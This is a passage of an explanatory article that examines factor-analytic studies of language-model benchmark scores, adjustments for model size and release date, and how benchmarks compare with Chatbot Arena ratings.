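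0.85² + 0.30² + remainder = 0.72 + 0.09 + 0.19 = 1

General ability accounts for 72% of the variance in scores, reasoning accounts for 9%, and the remaining 19% is specific to this benchmark. "Variance explained by the nominal task" can refer to the 9%, since reasoning is the capability in the benchmark's name. The name would be accurate because scores do partly reflect reasoning, but a model's rank would depend mostly on general ability.

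The specific part can include real skill as well as noise. If the benchmark's reliability is 0.95, noise makes up 5% of the variance, and the other 14% in the specific part is a repeatable skill that no other benchmark in the analysis tests. If the analysis added a second benchmark that needs the same skill, that skill would show up as a factor.

A small reasoning factor is also hard to detect. Two reasoning benchmarks with these loadings would correlate at 0.85² + 0.30² = 0.81, while either would correlate at 0.72 with a knowledge benchmark that has the same general loading. With 53 models, the number in Desai and colleagues' study, a correlation of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.07, so sampling error could easily obscure the difference in a single pair of benchmarks.

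### Shares of total and common variance

The general factor in the invented case explains 72% of the total variance. The two factors together explain 81%, which is the common variance, and the general factor accounts for 0.72/0.81, or 89%, of that. If one study reports the share of total variance and another reports the share of common variance, identical results could look 17 percentage points apart.

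Principal component analysis produces a third figure. It looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the total variance as possible, without setting aside a specific part for each benchmark. If p benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, a single factor explains a share r of the total variance, but the first principal component explains

[1 + (p − 1)r] / p

If six benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.50, the general factor explains 50% of the variance in scores and the first principal component explains 58%. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated, the factor would explain none of the variance, but the component would still explain 17%.

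The choice of method can also change the ranking of models. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, ran both methods on the same scores, and the two rankings of models on matching dimensions correlated at only 0.49 to 0.73.

### Choosing the number of factors

Researchers often choose the number of factors from eigenvalues, which show how much variance each successive component captures. A component with an eigenvalue of 3 captures as much variance as three benchmarks have. The Kaiser rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, on the grounds that a factor should explain more variance than a single benchmark has.

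Chance alone can produce eigenvalues above 1 when there are few models and many benchmarks. With random scores for 60 models on 44 benchmarks, the Kaiser rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, would keep about 18 factors. Parallel analysis guards against this by generating random data of the same size and keeping only the factors whose eigenvalues exceed the random ones. However, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) cites an estimate that parallel analysis gives the wrong number of factors in about a quarter of cases.

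Ilić and Gignac used parallel analysis, as did Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. Maimon and colleagues combined the Kaiser rule with a requirement that the factors together explain 85% of the variance. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) used the Hull method in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. This method weighs a solution's fit against its number of factors.

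### Estimates from five studies

Federiakin fitted a single general factor to the scores on each version of Hugging Face's leaderboard. The shares of variance given below for that study are averages of the squared loadings. Ilić and Gignac calculated theirs the same way.

| Study | Models | Tests | Factors | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 3, correlated | 33%, 31% and 17% |
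| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 1 general, 1 narrower | 65.6% for the general factor |
| Federiakin, older leaderboard | 3,792 | 6 | 1 | 77% |
| Federiakin, newer leaderboard, corrected for chance | 1,543 | 6 | 1 | 53% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 1 | 75% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 | 85% threshold for all eight together |

#### A general factor and a knowledge factor

Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests were meant to cover four human abilities: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and specialist knowledge. The tests correlated with one another at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests given to people. The correlations are higher partly because benchmarks have many items, which makes them very reliable. But even the six shortest tests, with at most 53 items each, had an average correlation of 0.63.

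Ilić and Gignac first tried a model with four separate abilities under a general one, but it did not produce a usable solution. They then fitted a general factor for all 12 tests and a second factor for reading and knowledge. The loadings on the second factor averaged 0.50, so in this sample reading and knowledge together accounted for about a quarter of the variance in the tests named for them. They found no separate factor for reasoning, so its share was too small to detect.

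Ilić and Gignac may have found no reasoning factor partly because the three tests they classed as reasoning were too mixed to reveal one. Two test arithmetic, while the third, HellaSwag, asks for the most plausible continuation of a short scene. HellaSwag correlated at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the arithmetic tests, but at 0.95 with WinoGrande, a commonsense test that they classed as reading. They also chose their final model after seeing how other models fitted the same data, so 65.6% is less certain than a figure given to one decimal place would seem.

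If the second factor covers six tests, the general factor accounts for at most 84% of the variance that the two factors explain. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) cites the study as finding that one factor explains 85% of the variance, but the study's own figure for total variance is 65.6%.

#### BIG-Bench Hard as a measure of general ability

BBH loaded 0.97 on Federiakin's general factor after correction for chance. The general factor therefore accounts for 94% of the variance in BBH scores, which leaves at most 6% for reasoning, skills specific to BBH and noise combined. The extra link between BBH and MuSR that Federiakin attributes to multistep reasoning contributes only about 0.05 to their correlation of roughly 0.55.

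BBH's high loading may come largely from averaging. Suppose a benchmark has 20 tasks, each with a loading of 0.5 on the general factor, so that 75% of each task's variance is specific to it. In the average, the specific parts mostly cancel out:

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75/20) = 0.87

The general factor would explain 87% of the variance in the average score, but no more than 25% of the variance in any one task. BBH's mix of logic, sarcasm and ball-tracking tasks could easily produce this effect. The 94% is therefore good evidence that the overall BBH score measures little that is specific to reasoning, but not that the individual tasks all test the same thing.

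A one-factor model can also fit poorly even when the general factor is large. Federiakin's one-factor model of the older leaderboard had an RMSEA, a standard measure of misfit, of 0.304, where 0.08 or more counts as poor. One problem was that HellaSwag and TruthfulQA scores had a correlation of about 0.46, while general ability alone would imply 0.61. Federiakin suggests that vaguely defined common sense may conflict with the factual accuracy that TruthfulQA rewards.

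#### Newer benchmarks

Haznitrama and colleagues analysed ten more recent benchmarks, including tests of coding, long documents and the use of software tools. All had high loadings on the general factor, from 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.943 for GPQA Diamond. Squaring these loadings shows that the general factor explains 59% of the variance in scores on the first and 89% on the second. So the general factor isn't limited to the older tests on which small models often guessed.

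The general factor may still reflect which tests are popular. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted Raven's matrices, in which the solver completes a grid of abstract figures, and found that scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with the average of 11 common benchmarks. The same scores correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract visual patterns. This is weak evidence of an ability that the common benchmarks miss, because the second correlation covers only six models, one of which scored three times as high as any other on ARC-AGI 2.

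### Why some studies find one factor and others eight

Part of the difference comes from how the factors are rotated. Suppose benchmarks A and B both load 0.8 on a general factor, and load 0.3 and −0.3 on a second factor that contrasts them. The general factor explains 64% of the variance and the contrast 9%. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees changes A's loadings to 0.78 and 0.35, and B's to 0.35 and 0.78. The general factor is replaced by an "A ability" and a "B ability", each explaining 36.5% of the variance. Both descriptions imply the same correlation between A and B (0.55) and leave the same 27% of the variance unexplained, so we can't tell from the scores which is right.

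Researchers who want factors that are easy to name prefer to rotate them. Burnell and colleagues did this and named their factors comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. They concluded that the capabilities of language models are not monolithic. But scores on their 27 tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, and the reasoning and comprehension factors correlated at 0.51, so their data are also consistent with a general ability.

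The choice of tests also limits which factors can appear, because a factor must be shared by several tests. Six benchmarks give 15 correlations, too few to support more than two or three factors. Burnell and colleagues included tasks that measure how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and these formed the language modelling factor. Most of these tasks also share an unusual scoring rule, so the factor could reflect that rule rather than a capability.

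Maimon and colleagues covered the widest range of tasks, 44 in all, including summarization, dialogue, law and medicine. All eight of their factors reappeared in nearly the same form when they removed 30% of the models at random. Some of the factors explain little variance, however. No task loads above 0.38 on the one they call social and ethical judgement, so it explains at most 14% of the variance in any task's scores.

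The names of factors need as much scrutiny as the names of benchmarks. Maimon and colleagues had language models propose names for factors based on the tasks with the highest loadings. GSM8K's loadings are split between "domain QA" (0.46) and "precision and fidelity" (0.39), and neither name suggests mathematical reasoning. Burnell and colleagues found that BBQ and TruthfulQA had the highest loadings on their reasoning factor, while two tests of deduction had loadings of only 0.40 and 0.28. They suggest that the factor may mainly represent complex inductive reasoning, so someone who considers deduction the core of reasoning would probably have named it differently.

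### Predicting missing scores

If a few factors account for most of the variance, a few scores should be enough to predict the others. Maimon and colleagues tested this on 20 models, leaving each out in turn. They estimated the left-out model's position on the eight factors from its scores on 12 tasks, then used that estimate to reconstruct its scores on all 44. The mean squared error was 0.095, so about a tenth of the variance in the standardized scores was unexplained.

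Zeng and Papailiopoulos studied newer and stronger models. They collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which cover 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. When they hid some scores and predicted them from the rest, using two factors gave the smallest errors. Two factors also explained over 90% of the variation in subsets of the data where every model had a score on every benchmark. This figure is a share of total variation from a method closely related to principal components, so it isn't directly comparable with Haznitrama and colleagues' 75%.

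Zeng and Papailiopoulos used a model's scores on five benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI 1) to predict its other scores with a median error of 3.93 points. They chose the five benchmarks using the same data, which biases the error downward. In a stricter test, they predicted the scores of 27 models using only five of each model's scores and data from before its release. The median error rose only to 4.83 points.

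These errors are small compared with the gap between weak and strong models, but they could easily put two leading models with close scores in the wrong order, especially since half the predictions miss by more than the median error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also say that a predictable benchmark can still be useful, since running it can show where a model fails or whether it has seen the test data.

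Predicting answers to individual questions may require more than a general score. Arda and Zheng (2026), in *SkillEval*, used a language model to identify the skills that 9,523 questions require, including questions from BBH and MuSR, and estimated the ability of 3,811 models at each skill. These skill profiles predicted answers to new questions more accurately than average scores did. This result is compatible with a large general factor, because skills that matter for particular questions can cancel out in a benchmark's average. But average scores are a weak baseline, since they ignore how hard each question is. A stronger baseline would combine a single ability estimate for each model with the difficulty of each question.

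### Models as a sample

The main objection to these studies is that they use whatever models developers released and someone tested, whereas psychologists usually try to test people who represent some population. Federiakin points out that it is difficult even to define a population of language models. Many of the models are also slightly altered copies of others, so they add little new evidence.

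To remove likely copies from their sample of 3,862 models, Ilić and Gignac dropped those with nearly identical scores, then those with similar names and the same number of parameters, until 591 remained. The results barely changed as models were removed, so obvious copies don't explain the general factor. But two developers can adapt the same underlying model and give their versions quite different names, and comparing names would miss this.

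A mixture of very weak and very strong models can produce a general factor by itself. Suppose half the models are weak at everything and half are strong, with averages three standard deviations apart, and that scores on different tests are unrelated within each half. Across all the models, any two tests would correlate at

(3²/4) / (1 + 3²/4) = 0.69

That is close to Ilić and Gignac's average of 0.73. Their sample may partly resemble this mixture. On the US history test, the median score was 79%, but the mean was 65% and the standard deviation was 31 points, which suggests that many models scored near the 25% expected from guessing.

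The shares of variance therefore depend on both the benchmark and the sample of models. If the models in the invented case differed only half as much in general ability, the general factor's variance would fall from 0.72 to 0.18. Its share would drop from 72% to 39%, and reasoning's would rise from 9% to 20%, even though the benchmark would still draw on the two abilities in the same way. A company choosing among a few leading models faces a similarly narrow range of general ability, so a figure such as 75% probably overstates how much general ability matters to its choice.

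In a small sample, one or two models can determine the result. On Burnell and colleagues' reasoning factor, two closely related OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, score 3.11 and 3.58, while only one of the other 27 models scores above 1. Those two models account for 78% of the variance in these factor scores. Without them, the tasks might not have formed a reasoning factor.

Factor analysis also assumes that the loadings are the same for every model. Federiakin doubts this, because models with different designs and training data may solve the same question in different ways. If one group of models answers a mathematics question by calculating and another by recalling similar problems, a single loading for both groups won't describe either group accurately.

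Borsboom and colleagues warn against inferring what happens within an individual from differences between individuals, and this warning would apply even to a perfect sample. If the parts of each model that handle law and arithmetic had nothing in common, but developers with bigger budgets improved both, scores in the two subjects would correlate strongly across models. Factor analysis would then indicate a general ability that no individual model has. Kearns makes the related argument that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for model size.

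Changing one model and retesting it shows more directly whether its abilities are linked. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten murder mysteries, its accuracy rose on MuSR's mysteries but hardly changed on six other benchmarks. A general ability that drives all the scores can't explain a gain on only one of them.

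## What remains after model size and release date are removed

Larger and newer models score higher on most benchmarks, so a general factor may partly reflect model size or release date. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different ones. It warns that sparse results spread over many years raise such correlations, because models released years apart perform differently on almost any task.

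*From Parameters to Performance* (2025), a study of how models' design relates to their scores, found that size and release date correlated most strongly with performance. Release date is partly a proxy for the amount of training data, which grew from about 1 trillion tokens for Meta's first LLaMA models to roughly 15 trillion for new models by 2024.

Maimon and colleagues found less evidence that size matters. Only one of their eight factors, truthfulness and instruction-following, correlated noticeably with size (0.72), mainly because of a single model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. But their rotation method can hide an effect of size by spreading it across several factors. If size correlated at 0.70 with a general factor, and rotation divided that factor evenly among eight uncorrelated ones, size would correlate at only about 0.25 with each.

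### Subtracting what size predicts

To residualise a score, researchers predict it from model size or release date and keep only the difference between the actual and predicted scores, called the residual. Suppose models with 8 billion parameters average 60% on a logic test and 50% on a history test. If one of these models scores 68% and 57%, its residuals are +8 and +7 points. Researchers then correlate the residuals instead of the scores. If models that are good at logic for their size also tend to be good at history for their size, something other than size must link the two tests.

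When scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of size, the correlation between the residuals is

r′ = (r₁₂ − r₁ₛ × r₂ₛ) / √[(1 − r₁ₛ²)(1 − r₂ₛ²)]

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the two tests, and r₁ₛ and r₂ₛ are their correlations with log size. Suppose the tests correlate at 0.80 with each other and at 0.70 with log size. Size alone would make them correlate at 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. Removing it leaves (0.80 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.61.

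The remaining correlation between tests may still reflect scale, because parameter count measures scale only roughly. A small model trained on a lot of text can take as much computation to train as a larger one trained on less. Suppose two tests each correlate at 0.90 with the true scale of training and have nothing else in common, so that they correlate at 0.81 with each other. If log parameter count correlates at 0.70 with true scale, it will correlate at 0.63 with each test, and removing it leaves a correlation of about 0.68 between them. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence of a general ability unrelated to scale.

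### BBH scores with size removed

Kearns residualised scores on 19 BBH tasks for 4,395 models from Hugging Face's newer leaderboard. Before this adjustment, the average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Correlations between individual pairs ranged from 0.11, for "sports understanding" and "web of lies", to 0.93, for "penguins in a table" and "reasoning about coloured objects", which both ask about the properties of things in a list.

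Scores can't rise above 100%, and the weakest models score about what guessing would give, so Kearns predicted them from size with an S-shaped curve:

expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(log n − β)))

Here c is the chance score, n is the number of parameters, α is the steepness of the curve, and β is the log size at which a model gets halfway from chance to a perfect score. Size explained from 12% (web of lies) to 52% (ruin names) of the variance in scores. A low figure can mean that size matters little or that the scores are noisy. The leaderboard didn't let models write out their reasoning, so many may have been guessing on web of lies.

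After Kearns subtracted these predictions, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated. The largest eigenvalue fell by only a fifth, from 11.70 to 9.34. Size explains some of the agreement between tasks, but models that do well for their size on one task still tend to do so on others. Differences in training data, which parameter counts don't measure, probably explain part of the remaining correlation.

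Kearns concludes that the general factor in earlier studies is best explained as a proxy for scale. The main evidence is a factor analysis of the raw BBH scores, in which one of five factors accounts for 72% of the common variance. Size explains 47% of the variation in models' positions on that factor, leaving more than half unexplained. It also explains 42% of the variation on the next factor, which accounts for only 16% of the common variance, so a strong link with size is not unique to the dominant factor.

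### Observational scaling laws

Computer scientists usually study the link between scale and performance with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's performance from the computation used to train it. A scaling law normally covers one family of models, such as the three sizes of Llama 2, because families differ in how much they gain from the same computation. That leaves only a few data points for each law.

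Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined many families by placing a short list of capabilities, S, between computation and scores. For a model from family f trained with computation C,

S = θ_f × log C + ν_f

where θ_f is how quickly the family's capabilities grow with computation and ν_f is its starting point. The capabilities then determine performance in the same way for every family. Each ordinary benchmark score is a weighted sum of them, and the success rate p on a more complex task follows

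log[p / (1 − p)] = β · S + α

where β gives the weight of each capability and α sets how easy the task is.

Ruan and colleagues estimate a model's ability from its benchmark scores by principal component analysis, without needing to know its training computation. This lets them include models such as GPT-4, whose training computation OpenAI has not published. They can also express a model's ability as the computation Llama 2 would have needed to match it. Suppose Llama 2 gains one unit of ability each time its computation grows tenfold. A model from another family that is half a unit better than a Llama 2 model with the same computation would then match a Llama 2 model with √10, or about 3.2, times as much.

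Across 77 models from 21 families, the first component explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three explained about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasizes mathematics and coding, and the third emphasizes mainly coding. Among models in the same family, which are built to the same recipe, the logarithm of computation explained over 90% of the variation in the first component, so within a family this component is close to a measure of scale.

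Across model families, the components contain information that training compute doesn't. When Ruan and colleagues fitted formulas to weaker models and predicted how stronger ones would do on tasks such as three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, the components gave much more accurate predictions than training compute did. They could also predict GPT-4's scores on two benchmarks for AI agents using the components of weaker models. If the general component were only a proxy for training compute, it should not have predicted better than compute itself, although compute is an imperfect measure of how well a model was trained.

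### Size inside the factor model

Kearns objects that principal components mix measurement error into the estimated capabilities, while ordinary factor analysis ignores size. The structured capabilities model, which Kearns proposes, combines the two approaches:

capability = w × log n + remainder

scores = loadings × capabilities + error

Here w is the effect of log size on a capability. The remainder lets two models of the same size differ in ability, and the error lets two equally able models get different scores. Kearns also converted the scores to log-odds, which turns the S-shaped relationship with size into a straight line.

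The model therefore differs from ordinary factor analysis in two ways, the change of scale and the size term. Kearns fitted all four combinations. Lower values of RMSEA, the measure of misfit, are better:

| Scores | Size term | Shares of common variance, largest factors | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
| Raw | Yes | Not reported | 0.089 |
| Log-odds | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
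| Log-odds | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

Kearns says that including model size shows that the dominant factor is illusory, but on the log-odds scale that factor is already split into three without the size term. Adding size changes one factor's share of the variance by one percentage point. The split must come from the change of scale, or from how factor analysis divides variance on the new scale.

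Adding size to the statistical model makes the overall fit slightly worse, but improves two indices that favor explaining the data with few parameters. This supports treating size as a cause of the capabilities, but does not remove its effect from them. Size still explains 38%, 55% and 42% of the variation in the three largest factors.

The three factors give some idea of what BBH tests. The largest loads most heavily on tasks such as counting objects, reading tables, evaluating Boolean expressions and recommending films. The second covers sarcasm, humorous names and judgements about causes, with moderate loadings for logical deduction and formal fallacies. The third covers tasks that require tracking many steps, such as following swapped balls. The factors thus group Boolean expressions with film recommendations rather than with formal fallacies, which is odd if they represent kinds of reasoning.

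Difficulty may explain the factors better. Scores on the first factor begin to rise in fairly small models, scores on the second in larger models, and scores on the third mostly in the largest. Scores on tasks that become solvable at about the same model size tend to correlate, even if the tasks require different skills.

#### Predicting a withheld task

Kearns also compared how well the methods predict a task they haven't seen. Each of the 19 tasks was the target in turn. Kearns estimated capabilities from the other 18, used the lowest 80% of scores on the target to learn how the capabilities relate to it, and predicted the top 20%. These are the mean squared errors on the transformed scale:

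| Prediction based on | All 19 tasks | Without "temporal sequences" |
|---|---|---|
| Size alone | 3.561 | 2.35 |
| Principal components | 1.473 | 0.99 |
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 | 0.89 |

The structured model had the lower error on 12 of 19 tasks, but its advantage over principal components is not statistically significant. Kearns reports a p-value of 0.637, from a test that appears to treat the two sets of errors as unrelated. Comparing the errors task by task suits the data better and gives a p-value of about 0.18. A single task, temporal sequences, accounts for 70% of the difference in average error. The principal components also came from raw scores and the structured capabilities from transformed ones, so even a clear advantage might have been due to the transformation.

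Both methods did far better than size alone, so scores on other tasks evidently carry a lot of information about a model that its parameter count does not.

### Removing release date

Developers of leading models seldom publish parameter counts, so studies of these models often adjust for release date instead. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) did this for 19 models with scores on five benchmarks. Release date explained between 47% (GSM8K) and 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. Removing its effect lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71, and the share of variance explained by the first principal component from 90% to 77%. All ten pairwise correlations stayed positive, so release date doesn't fully explain the general factor in this small sample.

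Krakauer also removed the first principal component, and seven of the ten correlations became negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer takes this as evidence of specialized abilities beneath the general one, but with five benchmarks, removing the component would produce an average correlation of about −1/4 even without such abilities. The component is nearly a plain average of the five benchmarks, so the residuals for each model must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above its own average on some benchmarks has to be below it on others. Release date is not calculated from the scores, so removing it doesn't have this effect.

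#### Twelve benchmarks from 2026

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), a larger and more recent study, uses data from the firm Artificial Analysis's leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Zhu kept 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid or practical work: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (work at a computer's command line), and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking (using tools to help a simulated user). The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

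The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, and release date explained about half of the variation in models' scores on that factor. After Zhu adjusted every benchmark for release date, the factor's share fell to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7, so the true change could be large or zero.

Zhu decided in advance to count a drop of at least 15 points as confirmation, and reports the result as a failure. Zhu based the threshold on a misreading of Kearns, in which controlling for size had cut the dominant factor's share from 72% to 41%. Zhu acknowledges the mistake but kept the threshold.

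The figures of 74.5% and 59.6% are rough because they depend on choices made in the analysis. With one configuration per model (89 models), the share starts at 90.2% and drops by 24.1 points. Among 58 models whose training computation is known, removing date lowers the share by 16.5 points, but removing both date and computation lowers it by only 9.3. Removing more can produce a smaller drop because the figure is a share, and the other factors can shrink too. The share also depends on extracting three factors. Parallel analysis supports only one, and with one factor the share would be 100% by definition.

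### No separate factor, but better predictions

Zhu tested in two ways whether the economic benchmarks measure something that the others don't. In the structural test, parallel analysis found only one factor after the adjustment for date, so the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks had their highest loadings on the same one. This is weak evidence of an economic ability, because other kinds of benchmarks also loaded heavily on that factor. AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge that penalizes wrong answers, loaded 0.69, more than the economic benchmarks τ³-Banking (0.54) and τ²-Bench (0.50). Terminal-Bench Hard, which Zhu classed as scientific coding, loaded 0.82. The factor may have more to do with agentic work in general, or with something else these benchmarks share.

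The predictive test withholds one economic benchmark and predicts its scores from the other eleven. Zhu made these predictions from either the average of the eleven scores or three factors, re-estimating the factors each time without the models being predicted. Release timing and scale explained 45.9% of the variance in the withheld scores, the average explained 77.1%, and the three factors explained 80.8%. The mean squared error was 0.037 lower with the three factors than with the average (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1.

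This gain appeared with two kinds of linear regression, but two methods based on decision trees did much worse with three factors than with the average, by 0.23 and 0.18. The tree methods were also less accurate overall, and 96 configurations are few for methods that have to learn the shape of a relationship from the data. That makes the linear results more credible, but the evidence would be stronger if the methods agreed.

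The gain is also not specific to economic work. Three factors improved linear predictions of the other eight benchmarks by slightly more, 0.048 on average. The test can't show whether academic scores alone are enough to predict economic ones, because whenever one economic benchmark was predicted, the other three were among the predictors. Withholding all four at once would answer that, but Zhu did not do so.

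#### How both results can be true

The two tests have different thresholds. With 96 configurations and 12 benchmarks, a second factor needed an eigenvalue above 1.57 to pass parallel analysis, and its eigenvalue was 0.91. Parallel analysis would therefore miss a real but small factor.

Such a factor could be small and still be useful. Suppose four of the twelve benchmarks each load 0.85 on a general factor and 0.30 on an economic one. Once the general factor is removed, the economic factor has an eigenvalue of only about 0.55, far below the threshold. But it accounts for 9% of the variance in each of the four benchmarks. Knowing each model's exact position on it could reduce the squared error of a prediction by 0.09, more than twice the gain Zhu found.

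Another, less interesting explanation is that an average gives all eleven benchmarks equal weight, while three factors let a regression give more weight to the benchmarks that most resemble the target. A single index with better weights might predict the target as well. Zhu tried the first factor by itself, but it explained only 11% of the variance in the withheld scores. A factor that carries most of the common variance should predict far better than that, so the factor scores may have been badly estimated, and testing them is a poor substitute for testing a well-weighted index.

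The tests also use different data, because Zhu removed release date before the structural test but not before the predictive one. Some of the structure that helps prediction could therefore reflect how quickly scores on different benchmarks have improved, rather than differences between models released at the same time.

### A two-test protocol for new benchmarks

Zhu recommends that anyone who claims a new benchmark measures something distinct should run both tests:

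1. **Structural test.** Adjust the new benchmark and the existing ones for release date, fit a factor model that allows the factors to correlate, and check whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor.
2. **Predictive test.** Withhold the new benchmark and predict it from the others, once with their average and once with several factors. Re-estimate the factors for each group of withheld models, use a linear method that limits the size of its weights, and report tree methods alongside it. The factors pass if they predict better and the interval for the gain excludes zero.

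Zhu interprets the outcomes as follows:

| Structural test | Predictive test | Zhu's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The benchmark adds a construct |
| Fail | Pass | It shares structure with the others that one index misses, but has no factor of its own |
| Fail | Fail | It measures the general progress trend again |
| Pass | Fail | Not given |

The protocol is easy to apply because it needs only the scores and release dates that leaderboards already publish. It also requires benchmark builders to state which kind of evidence they have. But the third interpretation can be badly wrong. A benchmark that measured something entirely new would fail the structural test, because a factor needs several benchmarks that share it, and the predictive test, because the other scores would not help to predict it. A benchmark that assigned random scores would also fail both tests, so the tests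 cannot distinguish a new construct from noise. Zhu recognizes part of this problem and says that a benchmark for a construct missing from the existing set needs an outside criterion.

It would help to tell these cases apart if a third figure were reported, the share of the new benchmark's variance that is repeatable but can't be predicted from the other benchmarks. This share would be near zero for a benchmark that only repeats the general trend. For a coin toss, the reliability itself would be near zero. A high share could still come from a quirk of the benchmark's format.

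### Confounder or capability

Whether researchers should adjust for model size or release date depends on how these raise scores. If larger models score higher because their size makes them reason better, adjusting for size removes part of what the benchmark is supposed to measure. Similarly, children's reading and arithmetic scores both rise with years of schooling. Adjusting for schooling can show whether children who read well for their year are also good at arithmetic for their year, but what they learned at school is still real ability.

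Kearns describes the general factor as an illusory proxy for scale, but even if size explained the factor completely, larger models could still have a general ability that smaller ones lack. The factor wouldn't show, however, whether this is a single ability or several.

Release date is more likely than model size to bring in a confounder, meaning something that raises scores without a matching rise in the capability. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt examine one candidate in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), the growing practice of using knowledge about benchmark tasks when training models. This differs from contamination because the models need not have seen the test questions, and the researchers don't regard it as malpractice. Newer models seem to get higher MMLU scores from the same amount of computation, but old and new models followed the same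 scaling law after the researchers adjusted for training on the test task.

On MMLU, much of the apparent advantage of newer models over older ones trained with equal computation came from preparation for that kind of test. Controlling for release date would remove some of the effect of this preparation, along with the effect of any real progress over the same period. Newer models may still be more capable overall, since developers have also trained them with more computation.

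Release date could also mislead because of contamination, which researchers can sometimes test for directly. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compared scores on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME 2025. Only models released after 6 February 2025 could have trained on the AIME problems. If that helped them, they should score higher on AIME than earlier models with the same MATH-500 scores. Among 90 models, the difference was in that direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.15), so a modest effect remains possible. Unlike a general adjustment for date, this kind of test can check for one suspected confounder without removing other progress from the scores.

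Leaderboard data can't fully separate these causes, because models that differ in date usually also differ in size, data and training methods. Experiments that change one of these at a time would be more informative. For example, developers could train models of several sizes on the same data, then train half of them further on one type of task.

The right adjustment also depends on who is using the score. A company choosing between models released in the same month needs to know how much a benchmark helps distinguish models of the same age, so it can adjust for release date or compare only recent models. A regulator who wants to know whether a model can carry out a dangerous task should use the unadjusted score. If a model's size and release date predict that it will solve 90% of the problems, and it does, its residual is zero even though it can solve most of the problems.

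## Comparing benchmarks by their correlation with human preference

Benchmarks can agree with one another and still miss what users value, so researchers also compare them with outside measures. The most common is the ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023 and later renamed LMArena and then Arena.ai. Visitors type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. If a benchmark ranks models in a similar order to the vote-based ranking, its makers often cite this as evidence that it is valid.

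### From votes to ratings

The share of votes a model wins would be a poor rating, because it depends on which opponents the model happened to meet. The Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a rating R and predicts votes from the difference between two ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Software finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. A model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of the votes between them, and one that leads by 400 points should win 91%. Two models can be compared even if no one has voted between them. If A wins 64% of its votes against B, and B wins 64% against C, then A is 200 points above C and should win 76% of the votes between them. This prediction would be wrong if C were good at exactly the things A is bad at.

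The ratings are only relative. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fitted ratings in the same way for its own smaller arena, and counted both ties and "both are bad" votes as half a win for each model. Two terrible answers therefore have the same effect as two excellent ones. *Project MPG* (Spangher, Li and colleagues, 2024) also sees this problem in Chatbot Arena's ratings.

Researchers compare a benchmark with the votes by calculating the correlation between benchmark scores and Arena ratings across the models that have both.

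### BBH, MMLU-Pro and MuSR

When Hugging Face introduced its harder leaderboard in 2024, it described BBH and MMLU-Pro as "quite correlated with human preference". It credited other teams with this finding and gave no figure.

*Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera et al., 2024) compares BBH's ranking of models with the Arena's. Across 20 models picked at random, the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.72, which means that they put about 86% of pairs of models in the same order. For MMLU and the Arena, tau was 0.76. The results go up to January 2024, before MMLU-Pro came out, so they support BBH's agreement with the Arena only for models of that time and don't cover MMLU-Pro.

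Hugging Face made no such claim for MuSR, and the result for BBH doesn't imply a similar one for MuSR. In Federiakin's analysis of the leaderboard, BBH and MuSR scores correlated at roughly 0.55. If BBH's correlation with votes were 0.80 across the same models, MuSR's could be anything from −0.06 to 0.94. MuSR's correlation with votes was probably low in 2024, since most models scored only slightly above chance on it.

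### One benchmark, several figures

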